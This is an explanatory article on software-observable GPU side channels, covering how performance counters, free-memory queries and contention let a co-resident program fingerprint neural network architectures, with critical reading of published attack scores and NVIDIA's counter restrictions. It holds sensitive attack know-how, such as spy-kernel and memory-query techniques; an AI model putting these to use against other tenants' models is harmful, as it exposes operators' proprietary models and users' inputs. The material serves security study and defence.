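# Software-observable GPU side channels that leak neural network architecture and inputs

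## How can one program learn about another that shares its GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs thousands of threads in parallel. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, but programmers now also use them to run neural networks. A single program often leaves part of an expensive GPU idle, so operators let several programs share one, or rent out the GPUs inside one server to different customers. The driver and the hardware prevent each program from accessing the others' memory, but programs on the same hardware still affect one another. One program's work changes how much memory is free, how long the others wait and how much power the chip draws. A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation that reveals something secret about it.

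In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues described what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs. Their spy was an ordinary program with user-level permissions. It could query the driver for the amount of free GPU memory, read performance counters (hardware registers that count events such as memory reads, meant for profiling), or time its own operations while the victim ran. Later work also used telemetry (the power, clock and temperature readings that the driver reports).

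A covert channel deliberately uses the same physical effects to pass messages between two cooperating programs. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, call the sender the trojan and the receiver the spy. Covert channels are much easier to build than side channels because the sender can pick the strongest signal available and repeat it, while a victim does nothing to help the spy. Naghibijouybari and colleagues gave two further reasons why fine-grained side channels are hard on GPUs. With thousands of active threads and small caches, a spy can rarely tell which computation caused a given cache miss. And when threads in one group take different sides of an if-else branch, the GPU executes both sides, which removes a timing difference that attacks on ordinary processors rely on. A working covert channel therefore proves that an effect crosses some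 boundary, but it is only weak evidence that a victim leaks anything useful across it.

### How a GPU runs a neural network

A neural network is a series of layers, most of which multiply their input by a large table of learned numbers called weights. Software runs each layer by launching one or a few kernels, which are functions that many GPU threads execute at once. The threads run on streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each a cluster of cores with its own small cache. All SMs share a larger second-level (L2) cache and the GPU's main memory.

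Most systems run each mathematical operation as a separate kernel, and a barrier makes each kernel wait for the previous one to finish. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds to thousands of kernel launches per inference step. Language models are especially regular because they consist of a stack of many identical blocks. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026) reports that a single compiled block has 13 kernels in OpenAI's GPT-2, 17 in GPT-3 and 21 in the newer GPT-OSS. Kernels also differ in how much memory bandwidth they use. In GPT-2, the large matrix multiplications used 70% to 80% of the available bandwidth, while the attention kernel, which relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the earlier ones, used about 15%.

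An observer who can measure memory traffic or running time sees a pattern of heavy and light kernels that follows the order of the layers. The pattern recurs at every inference, so the observer can average out noise over many repetitions.

The kernels in a trace do not always match the model's layers one to one, because compilers merge neighbouring operations into one kernel when they can and sometimes split one operation into several. GPT-3, for example, has the same architecture as GPT-2 but has four extra kernels only because it is larger. Cheng and colleagues compile a whole model into a single "mega-kernel", which removes the boundaries between kernels. To interpret a trace, an attacker needs to know something about the victim's software and GPU, and usually learns this by recording similar models on similar equipment.

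Language models add a second timing pattern because they generate text in two phases. In the prefill phase, the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass and produces the first token. In the decode phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, with a full pass through the model for each. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for earlier tokens, it stores them in the KV cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that this cache grows by one entry per token and has to be reread in full at every decode step.

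Prefill and decoding are limited by different parts of the chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations per byte fetched from memory. An operation is limited by arithmetic if its intensity exceeds the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth, and by memory otherwise. For an NVIDIA H100, *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000 trillion operations and 4.9 trillion bytes per second, so the threshold is about 204 operations per byte. When the model decodes for a single user, each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 and memory is the limit. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the same weight is used for all 1,000 tokens, which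 raises the intensity to about 1,000 and makes arithmetic the limit.

Prefill and decode look different to anyone who can measure memory traffic, and the number of decode steps tracks the number of tokens in the answer. Serving many users together raises the arithmetic intensity of the weight multiplications in decode, but not of attention, because each conversation has its own KV cache to reread.

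### Ways of sharing, and what stays shared

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns using the whole chip, which is called time-slicing. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues) measured the longest turn at about 2 milliseconds on three generations of GPU. Kernels from different programs never run at the same time, although data copies may overlap with them. Each program has its own address space and cannot directly read another's data, but all of them draw on the same pool of memory, and how long one program runs affects how long another waits. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says that there is no memory or fault isolation between programs sharing a GPU this way, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* adds that there is no compute isolation either.

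Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at once by routing their work through one server process. The programs keep separate address spaces but share memory bandwidth, caches and memory capacity. An operator can cap the fraction of SMs that a program uses, but the cap does not reserve any SMs, and according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, kernels from different programs may run on the same SM. Two programs cannot share a GPU more closely than this. Programs from different users are unlikely to share a GPU this way, however, because the server by default accepts only one user's programs, and a fatal error in one program brings down the others. Schieffer and colleagues call MPS unsuitable for sharing between users because of these shared failures.

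Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip in hardware into as many as seven instances, but they still share some resources. NVIDIA's MIG user guide (2025) says each instance has its own SMs, its own portion of the L2 cache and its own path through the memory system, so that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". That claim is too strong, because the instances share one power budget, and Schieffer and colleagues found that they slow each other down through power throttling. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) lists the PCIe link between GPU and server as another shared resource. Instances also share the last level of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a cache of recent memory-address translations. Citing earlier reverse engineering of NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, *Improving Multi-Instance GPU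 Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports that MIG splits the first two levels of this cache among instances but not the third.

A cloud provider can also assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine. No other customer's code then runs on the chip, but the virtual machine still runs on top of the provider's hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines.

Tenants using separate GPUs in the same server still share the server's other hardware. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that two GPUs with no direct link may still send their traffic to the server's main memory through the same memory controller. They were able to use one GPU to time the delays caused by the other's traffic.

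### Three secrets and three observers

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) divides what an attacker may want into architecture, parameters and inputs. The architecture consists of the network's layers, their order and their sizes. The parameters are mainly the weights, which are millions or billions of numbers and so far more data than a cryptographic key. Inputs are what users submit, such as an image or a prompt, and a language model's answers are just as sensitive.

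Architecture is the most exposed of these secrets, and weights are the least. A matrix multiplication of a given size performs the same operations whatever numbers the matrix contains, so its running time and memory traffic depend on the architecture and hardly at all on the weights, except in networks that skip multiplications by zero. *CloakLM* (2026) accordingly treats contention timing, in which an attacker measures the slowdown that a victim causes, as revealing only coarse properties like model size or architecture. For attacks on weights, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) assumes that the attacker already knows the exact architecture, and doubts that software power readings are fine enough to recover the weights. Inputs fall in between. Their content rarely affects the timing of a kernel, but their length does, and so does the length of the answer.

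How much leaks also depends on the observer's access. A co-resident user runs an ordinary program on the victim's GPU and can time that program and query free memory, but can read performance counters only where the administrator permits it. In Song and colleagues' set-up, the default policy reserved them for administrators. A tenant on another GPU of the same server has less access, essentially a clock and its own memory. The host, meaning whoever controls the server's operating system and hypervisor, has by far the most access. It can read all telemetry, decide what runs when, and pause a virtual machine at will. On a conventional server it hardly needs side channels, because it can read the victim's memory directly.

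Confidential computing aims to remove that direct access. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents the host and hypervisor from reading the machine's memory. AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX are the common versions. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the cloud provider's software. NVIDIA introduced a setting called CC mode with its Hopper generation, which extends the virtual machine's protection to the GPU. A host that can't read the memory directly has reason to study by-products such as timing and power.

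### How to read the results

Many of the published attacks are fingerprinting attacks. The attacker records traces of known models and trains a classifier on them, then records the victim and uses the classifier to find the best match. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026), a work on protocol testing, states the underlying assumption that every system under examination is equivalent to one of a set of known models. If the victim runs a model outside that set, none of the classifier's possible answers is correct.

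The classifier will usually give an answer even if the victim's model is not on its list. Kim and colleagues report an average F1 score of 94.40% (a measure explained below) for what they call "neural network recovery". The victim in their experiment trained one of 20 published image-recognition models, and the classifier had exactly 20 outputs. Unless the attacker adds a rule for rejecting poor matches, the classifier will label a twenty-first model as one of those 20. The same caution applies to *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2023), which calls its attack "model extraction" and reaches 100% on a list of 90 models. *InferNet* compares this attack with six earlier ones that also chose from lists, of between 5 and 20 candidates.

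Reconstruction is much harder than choosing among known models, because the attacker has to work out the layers and sizes of a network never seen before. Correctly identifying one of 20 equally likely models yields log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, and identifying one of 90 yields 6.5 bits. A ten-layer network in which each layer has one of eight possible widths has 8¹⁰, or about a billion, variants, so identifying the right one requires 30 bits, not counting the layer types and the connections between layers.

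A closed list of candidate models can still be realistic. Anwar and colleagues argue that developers now mostly fine-tune published models, in which case the attacker's list probably includes the right architecture. This argument doesn't apply to a company that designs its own architecture in private.

Each score should be compared with the chance level, which is the score from guessing. With 20 equally common models, chance is 5%; with 5 models, it is 20%. Plain accuracy is misleading when some answers are more common than others. Suppose a language model receives 1,000 requests and refuses 50 of them, and two attackers use a side channel to try to tell which ones it refused. Attacker A learns nothing and always guesses "answered". Attacker B flags 80 requests as refused, and 40 of those were. Both attackers are 95% accurate, even though only B learned anything from the side channel.

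| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all guesses that are right (accuracy) | 95% | 95% |
| Share of refusals found (recall) | 0% | 80% |
| Share of flagged requests that were refusals (precision) | none flagged | 50% |
| Share of answered requests recognised as answered | 100% | 95.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87.9% |
| F1 for refusals | 0% | 61.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of request, which are 80% and 95.8% for attacker B. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare refusals are, compared with the up to 95.5% that Song and colleagues report for detecting refusals. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. With a list of models, one averages the F1 scores for each model, so random guessing among 20 equally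 common models scores about 5%. F1 has no fixed chance level for yes-or-no questions. If half of all requests were refusals, an attacker who flagged every request as a refusal would score 67% without measuring anything.

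## How do performance counters reveal a network's layers?

Programmers use profiling tools to find out why a kernel runs slowly. These tools read the performance counters when the kernel ends. Naghibijouybari and colleagues sort NVIDIA's counters into five groups: memory traffic, instructions, use of the arithmetic units, caches, and the texture units used for graphics. Some counters, such as the number of floating-point instructions, depend only on the program. Cache misses and "issue stalls", in which an instruction has to wait, also depend on what else the GPU is doing.

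A spy exploits that dependence. In the 2018 experiments, the GPU showed each program only the counters for its own kernels, so the spy could not look up how much memory the victim had read. But the spy's kernel can repeatedly read the same set of, say, 1,000 blocks of memory. If nothing else is using the GPU, all of the blocks are soon in the cache and the spy counts no misses. If a victim's kernel then loads enough data to push out 300 of those blocks, the spy counts 300 misses on its next pass. The spy does not learn which addresses the victim used, but it learns roughly how much data the victim moved, and a large layer moves more than a small one.

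### Estimating the size of one layer

The neural network attack in *Rendered Insecure* used this effect with the spy and victim running at the same time through MPS. The victim was a program from the Rodinia GPU benchmarks that trains a small neural network by back-propagation. The spy placed at least one block of threads on every SM so that it could detect contention inside each SM as well as in the shared L2 cache. Some of its threads used parts of the cache while others used arithmetic units or main memory. Strangers rarely share a GPU through MPS, so few attackers would be able to run alongside a victim in this way.

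The spy launched several hundred short kernels, enough to cover one complete run of the victim's kernel, and read its counters after each. Naghibijouybari and colleagues built their traces from 100 such kernels and reduced each counter's series to a few summary numbers, such as its minimum, average, slope and skew (how lopsided the values are). A longer version, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), ranked these numbers by how much they revealed about the victim and kept the best 20. The most useful counters recorded reads and writes to main memory, cache throughput, L2 misses and issue stalls. This is expected, since a larger layer has more weights to fetch and update.

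The attack aimed to recover the number of neurons in the network's input layer, which the experimenters varied between 64 and 65,536. They recorded ten traces for each size and trained three standard classifiers. The best was a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the three recorded traces most similar to a new one and picks the most common size among them. It reached an F1 score of 86.6% and a precision of 88.6%. If the sizes were successive powers of two, there were eleven of them, so a random guess would be right about 9% of the time and a correct answer revealed about 3.5 bits.

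That is well above guessing but far from recovering an architecture, because the attacker already knew which program the victim ran and everything about the network except the size of one layer. The 2018 paper nevertheless describes the attack as reconstructing the network's internal structure. In 2019, Naghibijouybari and colleagues more cautiously called it a proof of concept and said they believed the same principles would extend to arbitrary models.

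### Would slower or coarser readings help?

Removing the counters would stop the attack but also deprive programmers of a tool they need. Naghibijouybari and colleagues therefore tested two milder restrictions, but applied them to the query for free GPU memory instead of the counters. They had used that query to identify which website a browser was loading. They retrained their classifier under each restriction, as a real attacker would.

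Limiting the query rate did not help much. The unrestricted spy program made about 16,000 queries per second, but with only two per second it still identified one of 50 websites with a precision of around 40%, against a chance level of 2%. Rounding the returned values worked far better. The smallest and most frequent allocations were 128 kilobytes, so rounding to multiples of 8,192 kilobytes hid most of them and reduced the classifier's precision to about 7%. Combining a rate limit with rounding to multiples of 4,096 kilobytes brought it down to almost 4%.

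The same rate limit was much more effective against a covert channel, in which one program signalled to another by allocating memory. The channel carried about 4,000 bits per second without restrictions and 2 bits per second when queries were limited to two per second. A covert channel needs a new reading for each bit, whereas identifying one of 50 websites takes only 5.6 bits, which a few readings may supply.

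Naghibijouybari and colleagues expected similar limits to work for performance counters but did not test them. Rate limits may be less effective than they expected, because a counter keeps counting between readings. An attacker who takes infrequent readings loses the order of events but still gets the totals, and later work on profiling found that totals can be enough to identify a model.

### Cutting a trace into layers

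Even under time-slicing, when programs take turns, the counters can reveal information about another program, because each program leaves the caches in a different state for the next. Naghibijouybari and colleagues launched many very short spy kernels that alternated with the victim's. After each switch, the spy incurred overhead, mostly in cache and memory traffic, that varied with the parameters of the victim's model. They reported the effect but did not build a full attack on it.

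*Leaky DNN*, published by Wei and colleagues in 2020, describes such an attack. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it recovered a network's architecture and layer dimensions from the delays around context switches, when the GPU changes from one program to another. Anwar and colleagues add that the victim had to be training its network at the time. They list the attack's targets as the layers' composition and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of neurons in a layer.

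Recovering layers this way takes two steps, which *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) describes for reconstruction attacks in general. First, the attacker records networks whose structure is known, trains a model to predict the sequence of layer types from the sequence of readings, and applies it to the victim's trace. Second, the attacker fills in the hyperparameters and works out how the layers connect. This works only if the attacker has already recorded every type of layer in the victim's network. *EZClone* notes that reconstruction attacks also handle rare layers and irregular connections poorly, and do not reproduce the architecture exactly.

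The length of a turn limits how much detail the trace can hold. On an NVIDIA Tesla T4, Anwar and colleagues measured average times of 236 microseconds for the most heavily used matrix multiplication in RoBERTa, a language model, and 73 microseconds for the main convolution in GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model. The longest turn that Kim and colleagues measured, 2 milliseconds, fits about 8 of these multiplications or 27 of these convolutions. A spy that gets one reading per switch may therefore get a single number that combines several layers. Training is probably an easier target than answering single queries, because large batches of data make each kernel run longer and the same sequence of layers recurs at every training step.

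Noise also hampers any method that relies on the order of events. Anwar and colleagues call such attacks fragile and say a defender can defeat them by randomising the order in which kernels run or by making the readings less precise.

### When totals are enough

*EZClone* and *InferNet*, two versions of one paper, do not use the order of events. Their data come from NVIDIA's profiling tool nvprof in its aggregate mode, which lists every kernel that a program used, with the number of calls and the total, average, shortest and longest running time, but not when each call happened.

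A profile of GPU kernels reveals a lot about a network's layers because NVIDIA's software libraries contain many versions of the same operation. For each convolution or matrix multiplication, the library picks the version that suits the layer's size, and the profile shows which one it picked. GoogLeNet spent 32% of its GPU time in a kernel for one fast convolution method. Its successor, InceptionV3, spent 39% in kernels that compute convolutions with Fourier transforms.

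The number of calls to each kernel can also hint at a network's depth. In ten runs of RoBERTa, Anwar and colleagues recorded 720 calls to one matrix multiplication kernel and 240 to another, or 72 and 24 per run. The large version of RoBERTa has 24 identical blocks, so these counts fit three calls to the first kernel and one to the second in each block. Someone who had never seen the model could guess the number of blocks from these counts, even without knowing the order of the calls.

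Totals are also steadier than traces because variations in scheduling, clock speed and contention change the timing of individual calls but largely average out over a whole profile. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used only three numbers about GPU kernels to identify all 36 image-recognition models in their version of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, with 100% accuracy. The revised version of the paper matched this on its 90 models, where random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

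Those scores come from tests in which the attacker's recordings and the victim's profile came from the same GPU model and framework. One recording per network worked about as well as 20 for most classifiers, because repeated runs produced almost identical profiles. The classifier was therefore doing little more than looking up a known record. Anwar and colleagues also ran tests in which the GPU model or framework differed. For these tests, the table gives the best result among seven classifiers and the result for random forest, which did best when the GPU model and framework matched.

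| Difference between the attacker's recordings and the victim | Best classifier | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Victim has a different final layer and other training data | 100% | 100% |
| Victim also pruned to half its capacity | 100% | 100% |
| Different GPU | 71–75% | 43–45% |
| Different framework | 58–64% | 41–52% |
| Attacker has recordings from both frameworks | 100% | 100% |

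The last column is the fairer guide, because a real attacker would not know in advance which classifier works best on an unfamiliar GPU. The two GPUs also belonged to the same hardware generation, and a larger gap could lower the scores further. Changing the framework lowers the scores because TensorFlow, the other framework in the test, uses mostly different kernels from PyTorch for the same network. An attacker can fix this by recording both frameworks, as the last row shows.

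The result for pruned models is less impressive than it looks. Pruning removes the least important weights, often by setting them to zero. If the kernels still multiply by those zeros, they do as much work as before and the profile hardly changes.

The main limitation of this attack is the access it requires. The attacker runs the victim's program under a profiler, nvprof, and gets a direct list of its kernels. In the attacks described above, the spy reads only its own counters and infers the victim's activity from contention. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues state that nvprof needs administrator rights. They name three situations in which an attacker could use it: a company has licensed its model as a program that runs on the attacker's own machine, a malicious administrator runs a device on which the model is installed, or someone has turned off the requirement.

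The first of these is a realistic threat to a company that sells a model in compiled form. But an attacker with that much control can also recover the network without a side channel. In a second technique, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues replaced the PyTorch library that the victim's program loads with a copy that had PyTorch's own profiler turned on, then converted the resulting log into code for the network. This recovers the architecture itself instead of a name from a list.

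### NVIDIA restricts the counters

On 9 November 2018, NVIDIA (2018) promised a driver update in a notice responding to *Rendered Insecure*. The company rated the severity as low, at 2.2 out of 10, and noted that an attacker would need local access to the machine. It released the update on 22 February 2019. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019) lists the first corrected drivers for consumer cards as 419.17 for Windows and 418.43 for Linux, with equivalents for older driver series and data-centre cards.

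At first, administrators had to take further steps after installing the new driver to restrict the counters, according to NVIDIA. Its later documentation describes the restriction as the default. Under the restriction, an ordinary user who tries to profile a program with NVIDIA's Nsight Compute gets only an error message. An administrator can still, in NVIDIA's words, "accept the security risk and allow access to all users".

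According to NVIDIA, these users can still read the counters:

- On Linux, the root user and any program with the general administrator privilege can read them. Since driver series R565, a narrower privilege for performance monitoring is also enough.
- Programs inside a container can read them if the host's administrator has opened the counters or started the container with administrator privileges.
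- Since series R610, an administrator can grant access to individual users or groups. One grant covers only a program's own activity, while a broader one covers the whole device.
- On NVIDIA's embedded and automotive platforms, the root user can read them after enabling profiling support in the device's configuration.

The R610 grants are more fine-grained than the old all-or-nothing switch, but an administrator cannot limit a grant to one GPU, so it applies to every GPU the user can already access. The old switch also overrides the grants if it is still set to allow everyone.

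Anwar and colleagues argue that profiling remains open on some clouds, partly because old versions of NVIDIA's tools may still work inside containers. However, the tool's age probably doesn't matter, because NVIDIA ties the restriction on profiling to the driver, and a container on a restricted host needs the host's permission whatever tools it holds. An old driver could allow profiling, but only if it predates February 2019 or runs on a system whose administrator never completed the extra steps.

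The restriction is more likely to be missing because an administrator deliberately removed it. The administrators of one group of servers disabled it on every server because users found it inconvenient, according to their log, ACSA's *Modification Record*. Kambli (2026), in *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, explains to customers of the cloud provider Crusoe how to do the same. This poses little risk if one customer has the whole GPU and trusts everyone who uses it, but on a machine shared by several research groups or companies, it lets users without administrator rights read the counters, as they could in 2018.

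The default setting stops an ordinary user from running the counter attack in *Rendered Insecure* or any version of the context-switch attack that reads counters. The attacks in *EZClone* and *InferNet* still work for someone who controls the machine or finds profiling unrestricted. The restriction hides the counts but doesn't remove the contention that produced them. A victim still pushes the spy's data out of the cache and slows the spy's kernels, and the spy can measure that delay with a clock.

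## What does memory allocation give away about layers?

NVIDIA restricts access to the performance counters, but any program can still query the driver for the amount of free GPU memory, which it uses to check whether its own data will fit. Under time-slicing or MPS, the amount reported to every program drops when a victim allocates memory.

### Reading free memory

Naghibijouybari and colleagues read free GPU memory in two ways. Programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general-purpose GPU computing, can call cudaMemGetInfo, which returns the free and total memory. OpenGL graphics programs can read free memory through the NVX_gpu_memory_info extension. AMD has equivalents for its own GPUs. Web pages cannot make such a query because WebGL, the browser version of OpenGL, does not offer one.

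The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which the command-line tool nvidia-smi uses, also lists the programs on a GPU and how much memory each one holds. On a typical Linux server, an ordinary user can see these figures for other users' programs, so they do not have to work out whose allocation changed the total. But inside a container the list is usually empty or incomplete, and on Windows the usual driver mode for consumer cards does not provide per-program figures.

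The spy records allocations by repeatedly querying free memory and subtracting each reading from the one before. Suppose the readings are 9,000, 8,608, 8,594 and 8,608 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). Some program has allocated 392 MiB, then another 14 MiB, then released 14 MiB. The spy learns the size and time of each event but not what the memory holds. If an allocation and its release both fall between two readings, the spy misses them. Naghibijouybari and colleagues report that the 2018 spy reliably caught every allocation when querying at its full rate.

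These records made the website attack possible because each page puts a different set of images and text boxes into GPU memory. Without restrictions, the spy identified websites from a set of 200 with 90% precision. The researchers did not try the query on a neural network, where its success would depend on how layers use memory.

### From bytes to layers

Image-recognition networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small square filters across their input. The input has one or more channels, each a grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. The layer produces one output channel per filter. If each filter is *k* numbers wide and *k* high, the layer's weights occupy

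*k*² × input channels × output channels × bytes per number.

The layer's outputs, known as activations, occupy

batch × channels × height × width × bytes per number,

where the batch is the number of images that the network processes together.

VGG-16, an image-recognition network, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. With 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, the weights of its first layer occupy 3² × 3 × 64 × 4 = 6,912 bytes. That layer's output for one image occupies 64 × 224 × 224 × 4 bytes, or 12.25 MiB. The first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its weights occupy 25,088 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or 392 MiB.

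| Layer of VGG-16 | Weights | Output for one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1st convolution | 6,912 bytes | 12.25 MiB |
| 2nd convolution | 144 KiB | 12.25 MiB |
| 3rd convolution | 288 KiB | 6.1 MiB |
| 13th convolution | 9 MiB | 392 KiB |
| 1st fully connected | 392 MiB | 16 KiB |
| 2nd fully connected | 64 MiB | 16 KiB |
| 3rd fully connected | 15.6 MiB | 3.9 KiB |

On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the driver typically allocates memory in steps of 2 MiB. The first convolution's weights are far too small to fill one step, and the first five convolutions together have only 2.1 MiB of weights, so a spy might see just one or two steps for all five. The first fully connected layer should be easy to spot because its weights fill 196 steps, about three-quarters of the network's 528 MiB.

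### Different layers of the same size

Even an exact size does not determine a layer's shape. In 32-bit numbers, an output with 64 channels of 224 by 224 takes 12.25 MiB. An output with 256 channels of 112 by 112 takes the same space, because it has four times as many channels, each a quarter of the size. A batch of four images with 64 channels of 112 by 112 also takes 12.25 MiB, as does a single image with 128 channels of 224 by 224 in 16-bit numbers.

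The size of a layer's weights is ambiguous too. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 512 input and 512 output channels has the same number of weights as a layer of 1 × 1 filters with 1,536 input and 1,536 output channels. Weights can also take up the same amount of memory as activations. For a batch of 32 images, the output of VGG-16's first convolution takes 392 MiB, as do the weights of its first fully connected layer.

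Context resolves some of these ambiguities. A program usually allocates memory for weights when it loads the model and for activations when it receives its first input, so timing helps to tell them apart. In a simple chain of layers, each layer must accept as many channels as the previous one produces. Suppose the attacker sees a 10 MiB drop in free memory and assumes that it comes from 3 × 3 filters with 32-bit weights. The true size lies between 8 and 10 MiB, so if the previous layer had 512 output channels, this one has between 456 and 568 output channels. Designers favour round numbers, so 512 is a good guess. But the guess depends on the assumed filter size, number format and previous layer, and an early mistake carries over into every later layer.

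An attacker can learn more from layer sizes by watching data move while the network runs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues studied unified memory in *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022). In unified memory, the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses, and the driver copies data to the GPU only when a kernel first needs it. The weights therefore arrive one layer at a time, and for each convolution the amount copied nearly matched the size of its weights. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid, needed new memory for their output but copied no weights. Normalisation layers and activation functions worked on data already on the GPU and needed neither new memory nor copying. Wang and colleagues used these patterns to recover the sequence of layers with 95% accuracy for almost all of their test networks. But their attacker was tapping the PCIe link between the CPU and GPU, which requires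 physical access to the machine.

### Total memory use

An attacker who misses the individual allocations can still read total memory use, but the total is a poor guide to the number of weights. *DeepPeep* (Jha, Mittal and colleagues, 2020) measured the memory that image-recognition networks used on an NVIDIA P100 GPU. AlexNet, with 61 million weights, used 1,015 MiB, while a version of SqueezeNext with 112 times fewer weights used 1,019 MiB.

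This is partly because SqueezeNext produces about 18 million activations per image, while AlexNet produces only 2 million. SqueezeNext also has branches and shortcuts between layers, so the software must keep several layers' outputs in memory at once. But much of the memory held neither weights nor activations. SqueezeNet 1.1 used 587 MiB, although its weights and activations, plus the gradients of both during training, would fill only about 64 MiB. The rest was presumably working space for the software and its libraries. An attacker therefore has to measure this overhead on similar equipment before they can infer much from the total.

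An attacker can separate weight memory from activation memory by changing the batch size, because weights take up the same space for any batch while activations grow with it. If total memory use is *M*₁ for a batch of *B*₁ images and *M*₂ for a batch of *B*₂, then (*M*₂ − *M*₁) ÷ (*B*₂ − *B*₁) is roughly the activation memory per image. Jha and colleagues found that this growth was much steeper for compact networks than for AlexNet, and they used it to distinguish MobileNet-V2 from MobileNet-V1. But they also used running times, power readings and profiler output, so their attack does not show how much an attacker could learn from memory use alone. Anwar and colleagues point out that the attack also requires access to the victim model during training.

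### Fingerprinting networks on small devices

The best evidence that memory use can fingerprint a network comes from small computers whose CPU and GPU share one memory. In 2019, Naghibijouybari and colleagues noted that such devices offer no way to query GPU memory, since the GPU has none of its own. Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, instead measured total memory use on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a board for running neural networks in products such as cameras and robots. The board comes with a monitoring tool, tegrastats, that any user can run. The tool reports total memory use and CPU and GPU load, and the attackers got a reading about every 1.6 milliseconds.

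The victim program loaded an image and a network, then classified the image. Patwari and colleagues recorded its memory use over 400 runs for each of eight families of networks, such as VGG and ResNet, and trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings to identify the family. They took the middle eight seconds of each recording and rescaled every reading to between 0 and 1, so the classifier had to rely on the shape of the memory curve rather than its height. Random guessing would identify the correct family 12.5% of the time.

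| Test on the Jetson Nano | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Memory, CPU and GPU readings together | 99% |
| Memory only | 98.3% |
| GPU load only | 94.2% |
| CPU load only | 89.2% |
| Variants missing from the training data | 87.2% |
| Networks adapted to smaller images and ten categories | 71.7% |
| Another program encrypting 10 MB of data | 86.4% |
| Another program encrypting 50 MB of data | 42.6% |
| Another program encrypting 100 MB of data | 16.9% |

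Memory was the most useful of the three readings. For variants left out of training, the classifier had to do more than match known recordings. For example, after training on VGG-11 and VGG-19, it had to place VGG-13 and VGG-16 in the same family. After retraining on two other Jetson boards, its accuracy on left-out variants was 79.8% on one and 95.6% on the other.

The classifier probably learned more from how each program loaded its network than from how the layers ran. A program that classifies a single image and then exits spends most of its time starting up and reading weights, whereas a camera that runs the same network all day would load it once. The drop to 16.9% shows that the attack depends heavily on having the device almost to itself. An attacker who knew about the other program could record training data with it running and might do better, but Patwari and colleagues did not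 test this. They suggest requiring administrator rights for tegrastats as a simple defence.

### What current software hides

Several common practices on server GPUs have made allocations much less informative than in the VGG-16 example, though none was designed to counter side channels.

PyTorch's caching allocator keeps the memory a layer has finished with and gives it to the next layer that needs some, which is faster than returning it to the driver and requesting more. A spy therefore sees memory use climb during the first inference and then stay nearly flat, even though the network still creates and discards activations thousands of times per second. The allocator also obscures the sizes of individual requests. By default, it packs requests of up to 1 MiB into blocks of 2 MiB, takes most other requests below 10 MiB from blocks of 20 MiB, and rounds larger ones up to a multiple of 2 MiB.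 Two of VGG-16's 9 MiB layers could share a single block, while the 392 MiB layer would still appear at its exact size.

Other software reserves most of the GPU's memory at startup. By default, TensorFlow takes nearly all the free memory before it loads a model, so every model has the same footprint. vLLM, a popular system for serving language models, loads the weights first and then reserves most of the remaining memory for the KV cache. By default, it holds roughly nine-tenths of the GPU's memory regardless of the model's size. Longer conversations do not change the amount of free memory either, because the cache's space is already reserved.

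Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, adds another unknown. VGG-16's largest layer takes up 392 MiB with 32-bit weights, 196 MiB with 16-bit, 98 MiB with 8-bit and 49 MiB with 4-bit. A language model that takes up 16 gigabytes could have 8 billion 16-bit weights, 16 billion 8-bit weights or 32 billion 4-bit weights. Quantised models also store scaling factors that convert the small numbers back to their original range, so their size is not exactly the number of weights times the bits per weight.

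MIG closes the channel between tenants more directly. A program inside one instance can query only that instance's memory, so allocations in other instances do not change the memory figure it reads.

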